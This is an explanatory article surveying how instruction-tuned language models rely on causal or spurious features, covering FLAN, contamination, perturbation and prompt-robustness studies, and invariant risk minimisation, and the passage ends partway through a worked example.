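# Causal and correlational learning in instruction-following language models, and its effect on unseen tasks

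## Instruction tuning, unseen tasks, and causal versus spurious features

In instruction tuning, developers take a language model pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus and train it further on many tasks at once. Each task includes an instruction in ordinary language, an input, and a target answer. The aim is a model that can do a task from its instruction alone, including tasks missing from the tuning data.

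A model can fit instruction-tuning data by learning what makes an answer right, or by learning cues that merely accompany right answers in that data. The cues work as long as new data resemble the training data. Several research groups have built training methods that steer models away from such cues and towards the causes of the right answer, hoping to improve their performance on unseen tasks.

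A training example has three parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Is the sentiment of this review positive or negative? |
| Input | The pizza was amazing. |
| Target | positive |

The model receives the instruction and the input as one stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the target more probable. This procedure does not mark "amazing" as the reason for the answer and "pizza" as irrelevant, so if both words predict "positive" across the dataset, the model can learn to rely on both.

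### Holding out whole task types

The standard early example is FLAN, a Google model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues presented in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They started with a 137-billion-parameter pretrained model and 62 public datasets. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

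Some earlier work called a dataset unseen if it was absent from training. Wei and colleagues count a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset from any task cluster it belongs to. To test natural language inference, they tuned a model on other clusters and also left out paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested.

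Zero-shot generalisation here means doing a task from its instruction alone, with no examples of it in the prompt or the instruction-tuning data. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 at this on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the template that scored best on a development set, so labelled examples of the unseen task helped choose the wording. The comparison with FLAN's own untuned base model is more informative. Averaged over templates, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3% on RTE, an inference dataset, and from 39.6% to 47.7% on the first round of the harder ANLI set. FLAN still had much room to improve. On MNLI, another inference dataset, it reached 51.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 92.2% for a model trained on the task itself.

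FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets that already resemble plain text completion, and instruction tuning worsened performance on held-out tasks in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The instructions themselves account for part of FLAN's gain. When Wei and colleagues tuned on inputs and outputs alone, the average score across four held-out task clusters was 37.3, compared with 55.2 with instructions. Adding more task clusters also helped, so the variety of training tasks could also explain any later method's gains.

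### New inputs, new domains and new tasks

"Unseen" can describe three different situations, and results from one do not automatically hold in another. Take a model that has learned sentiment analysis on restaurant reviews:

| Shift | What the test changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Fresh examples from the same source | Other reviews from the same website |
| New domain | The source of the data; the task stays | Sentiment of film reviews |
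| New task | The type of task | Whether one sentence follows from another |

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified more than 400 papers along similar lines in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They separate generalisation across domains from generalisation across tasks, and place tests for spurious correlations under a separate heading, robustness. Such tests usually concern a task the model has already been trained on. A study can therefore show that a model no longer relies on a misleading cue without showing whether it got better at new tasks.

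Write the data as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where x is the text and y the right answer. New inputs change neither factor. A new domain changes p(x), the kind of text that appears, and often little else. A new task changes p(y | x), because the same text now has a different right answer. Instruction tuning reduces this last change by making the instruction part of the input. The instruction and the text together determine the right answer, and the instruction is the part that is new.

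### What "unseen" can mean after web-scale pretraining

Wei and colleagues controlled what went into instruction tuning but did not have the same control over pretraining, which Hupkes and colleagues note is usual in such studies. Wei and colleagues looked for test examples that shared runs of roughly thirteen words with the pretraining corpus. Many did, though often only in background passages, and scores on the examples without such overlap were not generally lower.

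A check of this kind can find copies of test items. It is harder to find other training examples of the same task in the pretraining data, which would also mean the task is not new to the model. In *Task Contamination*, named for this problem, Li and Flanigan (2023) compared twelve models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on datasets released before and after each model's training data were collected. On the older datasets, the models significantly more often beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label. Release dates are indirect evidence, since other things also change with time, but Li and Flanigan also extracted task examples from some of the models. The results cover models from 2020 to 2023 and are weak evidence about what current ones can do.

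The practice has since become deliberate. Many developers now add a mid-training stage, on a smaller and better corpus, between pretraining and the final tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that instruction data making up as little as 1% of the training samples reduces the amount of instruction tuning needed afterwards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that FLAN's instruction data make up 16.6% of one 50-billion-token mid-training mix for the open model OLMo 2. The developers removed instances of their evaluation benchmarks, but this leaves the general types of task in the mix. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French-English model suite whose developers raised instruction-like data to about 20% in their fifth data mix, which also contained the training sets of popular benchmarks.

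*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones of equal pretraining compute by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data shrank both gaps to about half a point. The newer models' advantage seems to have come mostly from more practice at the kind of task in the test.

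Even when a model's training data is public, it can be hard to tell what the model has seen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for items that restate a test problem in other words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When they fine-tuned the model on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the other half but stayed flat on a related benchmark. Such a gain extends to new inputs but not to new tasks, though the related benchmark is a weak control because the model was already close to chance on it before fine-tuning.

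For most current models, "unseen task" can only safely mean a task absent from instruction tuning. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two models that share a base and differ only in their tuning, because both start with the same pretraining.

### A dataset from pizza lovers

*A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how a misleading cue arises. If the reviews in a sentiment dataset come from pizza enthusiasts, pizza will often appear in favourable reviews, and a model can learn a link between food and sentiment that reflects who wrote the reviews more than what sentiment is.

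Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through a similar case with two foods, pizza and sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1. Favourable pizza reviews and unfavourable sushi reviews each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. The food therefore matches the label, pizza with positive and sushi with negative, in a share (1 + α)/2 of all reviews. Setting α to 0.8 gives a match of 90%. If the next thousand reviews come from sushi lovers, α might be −0.8, and the match drops to 10%:

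| Reviews per thousand | From pizza lovers | From sushi lovers |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | 450 | 50 |
| Sushi, negative | 450 | 50 |
| Pizza, negative | 50 | 450 |
| Sushi, positive | 50 | 450 |
| Accuracy of a model that goes by the food | 90% | 10% |

Answering "positive" every time would score 50% on either set, so the model that relies on the food does much worse on the new reviews than a system that ignores the text. If food and opinion were unrelated among the new reviewers (α = 0), its accuracy would fall to 50%. A model that relies on the opinion words keeps its accuracy on the new reviews. Suppose sarcasm and odd phrasing limit that accuracy to 85%. The food-based model then scores higher on the training data, 90% against 85%, so ordinary training favors it.

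A structural causal model makes the difference between the two cues explicit. It is a set of equations, drawn as a graph of arrows, that state how each variable comes from its causes. One for the reviews needs five variables:

```
D ──> C ──> F
      │
      └───> A ──> Y
```

D is the origin of the dataset, C is what a writer set out to say, F is the food named in the review, A is the wording of the opinion, and Y is the sentiment label. The last three have the equations

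F := f(C, noise), A := g(C, noise), Y := h(A, noise),

where ":=" means "is produced from" and each noise term is independent of the others.

No arrow leads from F to Y. They correlate because C influences both, and the dataset's origin determines the pattern of C. C is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. The food is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. The wording of the opinion is a *causal feature*, one that helps determine the correct answer for the task. Pizza lovers and sushi lovers are two *environments*, sources of data between which correlations may differ. The relation between A and Y shows *invariance* because "delicious" is praise in both groups, while the relation between F and Y reverses.

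An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to take. Among the pizza lovers' reviews, 90% of those that mention pizza are positive. If we write "pizza" into every review and leave the rest of the text alone, 50% of the reviews are positive, the same share as if we had written in "sushi". The two percentages differ because the intervention cuts the arrow from C to F. This intervention edits the finished text, whereas serving the reviewers a different dinner would be another experiment and might well change their opinion. A model has *counterfactual invariance* with respect to the food if its answer stays the same under such an edit.

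Some suspicious cues, unlike "pizza", do affect the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two quantities to distinguish a film title such as "Titanic" from the word "not". The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. Both are near zero for "Titanic". "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, because its effect depends on what it negates. The paper still calls "not" spurious because it cannot determine the label alone. By the definition of a causal feature above, however, "not" is causal, and a model forced to ignore it would misread "not delicious".

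Correlations cannot show whether a feature is causal or spurious, so someone has to supply knowledge of the task. Eisenstein shows this with a dataset in which half of the favourable reviews have the form "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable reviews have the form "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". "Delicious" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, yet swapping it for "disappointing" reverses the meaning of any sentence containing it. The direction of causation is also debatable. A writer may have had the verdict in mind before choosing the words, in which case the label causes the text, whereas an annotator has to read the text to arrive at the label, so the text causes the label.

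### The hypothesis

Relying on causal features is different from being able to answer questions about causes. COPA, one of FLAN's test sets, measures commonsense causal reasoning by asking for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. FLAN scored 90.6%, and its untuned base model scored 90.0%. These scores don't show which features of the text the models relied on, and a model could in principle do well on COPA using spurious cues. Conversely, a sentiment classifier can rely entirely on causal features without being able to say why anything happens.

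The hypothesis under test is that models that rely on causal features do better on unseen tasks. Chen and colleagues argue for it by saying that spurious correlations may change drastically in a new task, while causal relationships stay the same across domains. But a new task, unlike a new domain, can change which features are causal. If a model that classifies sentiment is given reviews by sushi lovers, the domain is new but the task is the same, and ignoring food words still helps. If the model is instead given the original reviews with the instruction "Which food is this review about?", "pizza" becomes the causal feature and "amazing" becomes irrelevant. A model that had learned to ignore food words would fail at this new task. To do well at both tasks, it would have to work out from the instruction which features matter.

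## Tests of what instruction-tuned models rely on, and what they show

When pizza and praise occur together, a model that relies on the opinion words gives the same answer as one that relies on the food, so a test score alone cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers change one part of the input and check whether the answer changes.

### Two kinds of edit

The correct label for the review "The pizza was amazing" is "positive". Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "awful" changes it to "negative". Each replacement produces a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in only one respect.

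| Edit | Right answer | If the model's answer stays | If the model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" to "sushi" | Stays | Correct | The model depends on the food |
| "amazing" to "awful" | Changes | The model is not using the opinion word | Correct |

A good test needs both edits. A model that answers "positive" to everything would pass any test that edits only the food, because its answer never changes. Similarly, a test of whether a model uses its instructions should check that its answers stay the same when an instruction is reworded and change when it is replaced with another task's instruction.

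Perturbation tests make such edits on a large scale, by rule or with the help of another language model. The resulting pairs are less controlled than handmade ones, because an edit can change more than intended or produce a text unlike anything in the training data. A model may then fail because the text is strange, regardless of what it relied on in the original.

### Damaging the instruction

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested models on RTE, a natural language inference dataset, and changed only the instruction. One of their main models was T0, which its developers had tuned on more than 60 datasets but on no inference data, so inference was a new task for it. Some of the 30-odd templates asked for inference ("Are we justified in saying…?"). Others asked a different question ("Is that grammatically correct?"), put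 an unrelated remark between the two input sentences, or added no text at all.

T0++, the variant of T0 trained on the most datasets, got 78% of the RTE items right both when the prompt asked for inference and when it asked about grammar. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%, the constant-label baseline. Some misleading prompts produced lower scores. On average, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other kind of template, and it was the only model in the study to do so.

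Webson and Pavlick argue against two other explanations. The models reached 78%, well above the baseline, so they were not so poor at inference that no instruction could help. They also did far worse with templates that had no added text, which would not have happened if they had ignored the instruction altogether.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested the assumption behind the experiment, that people would do badly with such prompts. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English between the sentences, people still scored 79% on inference, close to T0++ at 83% and GPT-4 at 75%. Good performance under an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model processes instructions differently from a person.

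People and most models responded differently to misleading prompts. Webson and colleagues chose items on which inference and the stated task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the respondent was doing. People mostly did the stated task. T0++ and Flan-T5, a later model tuned on FLAN-style data, tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but not on every prompt. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people judged the meaning and so scored 0% on inference, while GPT-4 scored 100%. Each misleading prompt had only five items, so the scores for single prompts are rough.

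Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a model on incomplete or incorrect instructions. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection in which each task has a written definition and worked examples, and tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks before testing it on 119 others. In some runs, they cut each classification task's definition down to its list of possible answers and removed the definitions of generation tasks entirely. In other runs, they kept the definitions but used examples with wrong outputs in the right format.

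The models kept most of the gain from tuning despite either kind of damage. Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 22 for the untuned model to about 46. Using false examples instead of true ones made almost no difference with up to 50 training instances per task, and true examples were only slightly better at 200.

To find out where the gain came from, Kung and Peng built a baseline that picks at random from the allowed answers:

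| System | Exact match on classification tasks |
|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 12.8% |
| Random choice among the allowed answers | 42.6% |
| T5 tuned on one instance per task | 43% |
| T5 tuned on 200 instances per task | 52% |

Tuning on one instance per task also raised the share of answers in the allowed format from 27% to 97%. Learning the format can therefore account for all of the early gain on these tasks. Only about the last 9 points are above what guessing would score. Format errors can also hide ability. T0 scored 34.0% on the same collection, below the random baseline, but 51.3% once Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed answers.

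However, the design left the model other ways to work out the task. The runs with stripped definitions still had two worked examples in the prompt, and the runs with false examples still had the full definition. The tests therefore did not strictly measure zero-shot generalisation, and a model that understood either the definition or the examples well could have made up for damage to the other.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, ran tests with and without the examples. They tuned T5 on intact instructions from the same collection and edited the definitions only at test time. These are the exact-match scores on textual entailment, another name for inference:

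| Definition at test time | Definition only | Definition and two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 40.1% | 46.6% |
| Sentences in random order | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| Common function words deleted | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| Words in random order | 8.6% | 41.5% |
| Another task's definition | 1.2% | 28.3% |

The model clearly depends on the definition when it has no other guide to the task. Two examples replace most of what the definition provides, which may be why performance fell so little when Kung and Peng stripped definitions. How well the model understood the definitions is less clear. A score of 1.2% is far below guessing, so nearly all the answers must have been outside the label set. A model that fully understood the other task's definition would produce such answers, but so would one that had picked up only the output format from it.

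These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since most of the models are small by current standards and there were signs by 2023 that newer models behaved differently. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on varied instruction data generated with an OpenAI model. Stripping the definitions at test time lowered its Rouge-L on generation tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, but its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. GPT-4 also followed misleading prompts more often than earlier models did. Both results suggest that later models make more use of what an instruction means. Webson and colleagues suggest more pretraining, better tuning data and training on human feedback as possible reasons, but OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4 to tell which of them mattered.

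### Keeping the form and breaking the meaning

A model may also go by the grammatical form of a question. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe form by the sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If questions about countries usually have this pattern in training, a model might learn to answer the pattern with a country. The study uses five versions of each prompt:

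| Version | Example | Same pattern | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that relies on meaning should do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions and fail on the antonym and disfluent ones. If a model still answers "France" to those two, it may be relying on the sentence pattern, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To distinguish these explanations, Shaib and colleagues put the same pair of names into a sentence pattern from another subject area. A model that memorised the pair should still answer correctly, while one that relies on the pattern should do worse.

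They first built a training set in which pattern and subject matched perfectly. They took facts of 17 kinds from Wikipedia data, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, so that no single word would give the subject away. For countries, one sentence said that X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y. They then fine-tuned models from the OLMo 2 family on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could supply Y. The 13-billion-parameter Instruct model scored as follows:

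| Version | Own pattern | Another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the sentence pattern cut accuracy by more than half, while reversing the meaning barely changed it. On the exact version, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so size did not help much. Size did help with paraphrases in the familiar domain, where the score rose from 0.53 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the largest.

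Accuracy fell to 0.13 on the disfluent prompts, even though they have the same sequence of parts of speech as the originals. That sequence alone is therefore not enough to produce the answer. The models also seem to need a fluent sentence with familiar content.

The training set was also extreme in having a single pattern for each subject, which is far from true of ordinary instruction data, so the experiment shows what a model can learn but not what it usually learns. Another problem is that the wording was vague. A sentence saying that X has an association with Y doesn't specify whether Y should be a country or a genre, and in this dataset the pattern was the main clue in the wording to which one was meant. Arguably the pattern was part of the instruction, in which case a model was right to use it.

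The antonym and disfluent prompts raise a similar doubt, because a model that repairs a garbled question would give the same answers as one that matches grammatical patterns. For example, "Where is Paris undefined?" has no right answer, but a person who assumed a slip of the tongue might well say France. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how language models recover from prompts with deleted, replaced or scrambled words.

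Shaib and colleagues then tested models as their developers had released them, using prompts from the FLAN collection. Outsiders seldom know which patterns a model met with which content, so the study used the model's own results to sort them. If a model answered an item correctly with a given FLAN template, that template counted as in-domain for the item, and the templates that failed counted as cross-domain. The table gives the in-domain score followed by the cross-domain score on two datasets, one on the sentiment of tweets and one on inference:

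| Model | Sentiment, synonym | Sentiment, antonym | Inference, synonym | Inference, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.35, 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.44 | 0.53, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.72 |

Shaib and colleagues interpret the drops as reliance on the link between grammar and domain, and Llama-4's steady scores on inference as a sign of memorisation. This evidence is weaker than that from the fine-tuned models, because the sorting method itself produces part of the drop. A model that succeeds with one template and fails with another will probably do the same with light rewordings of the two, whatever caused the difference. Only OLMo is known to have trained on these datasets, and Shaib and colleagues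 call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. OLMo's scores on tweets also don't fit the explanation very well. Its in-domain score is high for synonyms but only 0.46 for antonyms and 0.15 for disfluent prompts, which by the study's criteria looks more like reliance on particular words.

A "cross-domain" test here combines familiar content with a sentence pattern from elsewhere, so neither the source of the data nor the task has to be new to the model.

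### Changing only the surface

Many tests change how the input looks but not what it means. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the options labeled 1 to 4, A to D, or with Roman numerals, and told the models to respond with the label only. In another test they left the options blank, so the models could only guess. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, they also measured how often answers used one of the permitted labels.

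| Labels | Mean accuracy | Accuracy with blank options (guessing: 25%) | Answers with a permitted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | 23.3% | 98.8% |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | 13.9% | 51.2% |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | 13.0% | 44.1% |

One 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 80.6% with ordinary numbers as labels to 8.4% with Roman numerals. Random guessing would give 25%, so a loss of subject knowledge can't explain the drop. Many models answered with an ordinary number when the prompt called for a letter or a Roman numeral, and Lim and Lim gave credit only for an exact match. When they also accepted ordinary numbers, the number of models with more than 80% acceptable answers rose from 7 to 13. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model follows a simple format instruction, which a previously learned habit can override. Some models hardly varied, such as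 Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, which stayed between 78.7% and 79.9% under all three kinds of label. All the models were open-weight and compressed to 4-bit precision, and the largest answered only 5% of the questions.

Lim and Lim also compared five tuned models with their own base versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without examples in the prompt. Tuning raised mean accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the spread in accuracy between label types in only five. So instruction tuning can improve performance without making a model more invariant to label type.

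Strict scoring can exaggerate this kind of sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt and scored the answers both by conventional rules and with a language model as judge. Under the conventional rules, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when the language model judged the answers.

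The judge removed most of the variation in average scores, but individual answers still varied. Human annotators found that for 73% of questions, the answer was either right under all twelve wordings or wrong under all twelve. For the other 27%, it was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the average score can stay steady even when many answers change.

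Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured these cancelling changes directly in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*. A retrieval-augmented model answers questions using documents that a search system adds to its prompt. The researchers altered the documents' style, sentence order, file format or metadata, or paraphrased them with a language model. They then used another model to check that the old and new versions implied each other, and a text search to confirm that the answer was still there.

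On questions that Mistral-7B could also answer without a document, simplifying the document's style left accuracy almost unchanged, moving it from 73.0% to 73.4%. But 7.3% of the answers went from right to wrong, and 7.7% went from wrong to right. Converting the documents to HTML did more harm, with 9.3% of the answers going from right to wrong and 3.7% from wrong to right. When the model couldn't answer a question without a document and the document didn't contain the answer, the outcome stayed the same in about 99% of cases, because the model was wrong both before and after the change.

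To test larger models, Yang and colleagues selected items on which two small models had been inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 was consistent on 96.5% of these when the style changed, compared with 84.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, so reasoning at length did not help. Qwen2.5 models generally became more consistent with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion-parameter model was less consistent for most types of edit.

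They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give the right answer with both versions of a document. On documents from the same source, consistency under style changes rose from 10.0% to 96.5%. The starting figure was so low because they had picked items on which this model was inconsistent. On questions and web pages from other sources, consistency rose only from 87.5% to 88.5%, while training the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones reached 94.5%. This second test used a new domain, but the task was still question answering.

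Sensitivity to surface changes has not disappeared in newer models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small edits to standard benchmarks and checked that the questions remained answerable. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points from the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
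|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst edits, so a typical edit would lower scores less. The two commercial models handle stray characters much better than the small Llama model does, but typing errors still lower their scores by several points.

Romanou and colleagues also separate the difficulty of the questions from sensitivity to the wording. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

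Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The variance between questions measures how much the questions differ in their average results over all wordings. The variance within questions measures how much the results for a single question change with its wording, averaged over all questions. A question that a model gets right under nine of ten wordings has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a question with the same outcome under every wording has a variance of zero. Variance within questions made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares may include some random variation between runs.

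Written reasoning also helped little here. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under the most damaging word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in thinking mode, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested. Its accuracy on clean text was almost the same as in standard mode. The GPT-5.4 result comes from samples of only 100.

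Newer models also differ widely. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a short program will do, and whether they still can after a change to its input. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original problems. With changed inputs, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 20 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The drop could mean that GPT-5.2 had partly memorised the published problems, though the comparison does not prove it.

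None of this is direct evidence of spurious features as defined earlier. Unlike "pizza" in the restaurant reviews, typing errors and extra quotation marks presumably don't go with any particular answer, so relying on them wouldn't improve a model's predictions in training. If they lower its accuracy, the model lacks invariance, but it hasn't necessarily learned a misleading correlation. Accuracy may drop because of how models split text into pieces, since a misspelt word often produces unfamiliar ones. Conversely, some features that look superficial are causal for certain tasks. Yang and colleagues treat a document's date as irrelevant because their questions rarely depend on time, but the date matters for the question "Who is the current president?"

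### Predicting answers from word counts

Another approach is to look for cues in the benchmark itself. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, named their study after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They trained simple classifiers on features of the questions in 19 benchmarks, such as counts of single words and word pairs. Such a classifier cannot reason about space or the law, so if it predicts the answers well, the benchmark contains cues that have little to do with the ability being tested.

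They measured success with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of correct predictions and P_e the share expected by chance. With two equally likely answers, an accuracy of 80% gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The best classifier exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on some, including a test of spatial inference and a legal test about corporate lobbying.

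A language model may not use a cue that is present in the data. The classifiers learned the cues from the benchmark's own labels. A language model that answers from the instruction alone has not had that training, unless the benchmark leaked into its data or its instruction-tuning tasks contained the same cues. Even a model that had the chance to learn a cue might instead answer from the meaning of the question, which gives the same answer as the cue on most items.

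To look for actual use, Pacchiardi and colleagues divided the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and compared the accuracy of 44 language models on the two groups. A simple calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose a model goes by the cue on a share q of the items. On the rest it goes by the meaning and is right with probability a. Its accuracy is then

- q + (1 − q)a where the cue points to the right answer,
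- (1 − q)a where the cue points to a wrong one.

The difference is q, the model's reliance on the cue. If the items with a helpful cue are also easier, so that going by the meaning works on them with probability a + d, the difference becomes q + (1 − q)d. A model that never uses the cue (q = 0) would still show a difference of d.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found gaps for some model families. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values were about 0.06 for models from Meta and OpenAI and 0.09 for those from Mistral AI and Writer. They found little or no sign of a gap for several other families, including Google's, but most of these had only two models in the comparison. They call the results inconclusive, partly because the items their classifiers predicted correctly may also be the easier ones.

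Editing the test items so that a cue disappears or points to the wrong answer would give better evidence. For example, researchers can swap event names in reasoning problems. They can also plant a cue during preference training, so that they know the model had a chance to learn it, or look for the cue's effects inside the network.

A benchmark designed to prevent shortcuts can still allow others. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similar questions about cause and effect that have opposite answers, so a model that reuses the answer to the most similar question it has seen should get it wrong. Models might still exploit patterns in the phrasing, so each type of question is written both as a direct question and as a statement to judge true or false, to make the phrasing reveal less about the answer.

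## When a relation that is stable in training stays useful on a new task

The usual argument for learning causal features is based on invariance. If a cue works because it helps determine the answer, it should keep working on data from a different source. A learner with data from several sources can therefore keep only the relations that are the same in all of them. Statisticians developed this idea for tables of measured variables, and machine-learning researchers extended it to images and text. The argument applies to new domains, and extending it to new tasks requires a further premise.

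### Finding causes by what stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a familiar property of structural causal models. Let Y be the variable to predict and S the set of its direct causes. An intervention on any variable other than Y leaves the equation for Y alone, so in every environment e

Y^e = g(X_S^e, noise^e),

with the same function g and the same distribution of noise. The causes themselves may have any distribution.

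Peters and colleagues use this property to search for causes. For every subset of the available variables, their method fits a regression and tests whether its errors have the same distribution in each environment. It discards the subsets that fail and reports only the variables common to all those that pass. The method doesn't require knowing which variables the environments changed. It is cautious in that it reports no causes when the environments are all alike, because even the empty subset then passes.

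The guarantee assumes that no environment changes the equation for Y and, mostly, that no hidden variable influences Y. If a direct cause of Y is missing from the data, the remaining ones may fail the test.

Text does not suit this method. Single words are poor candidates for causal variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable added. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead let a model construct its own features. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Writing R^e for the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the Φ and w that

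minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

The sum is needed because a model that ignores its input can also satisfy the condition. The condition itself is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ produces the final score and w only scales it. If making the model more or less confident would lower its loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, which adds a penalty weighted by λ.

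### A stable cue and a better shortcut

Suppose reviews come from two websites and half of them are positive. The opinion words point to the right sentiment in 75% of the reviews on both sites. The food named in the review points to the right sentiment in 90% of the reviews on the first site and 80% on the second. On a third site, which the model has never seen, the food points to the right sentiment only 10% of the time. The two cues' errors are independent.

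| Model goes by | Site 1 | Site 2 | Sites 1 and 2 pooled | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion words | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Food | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

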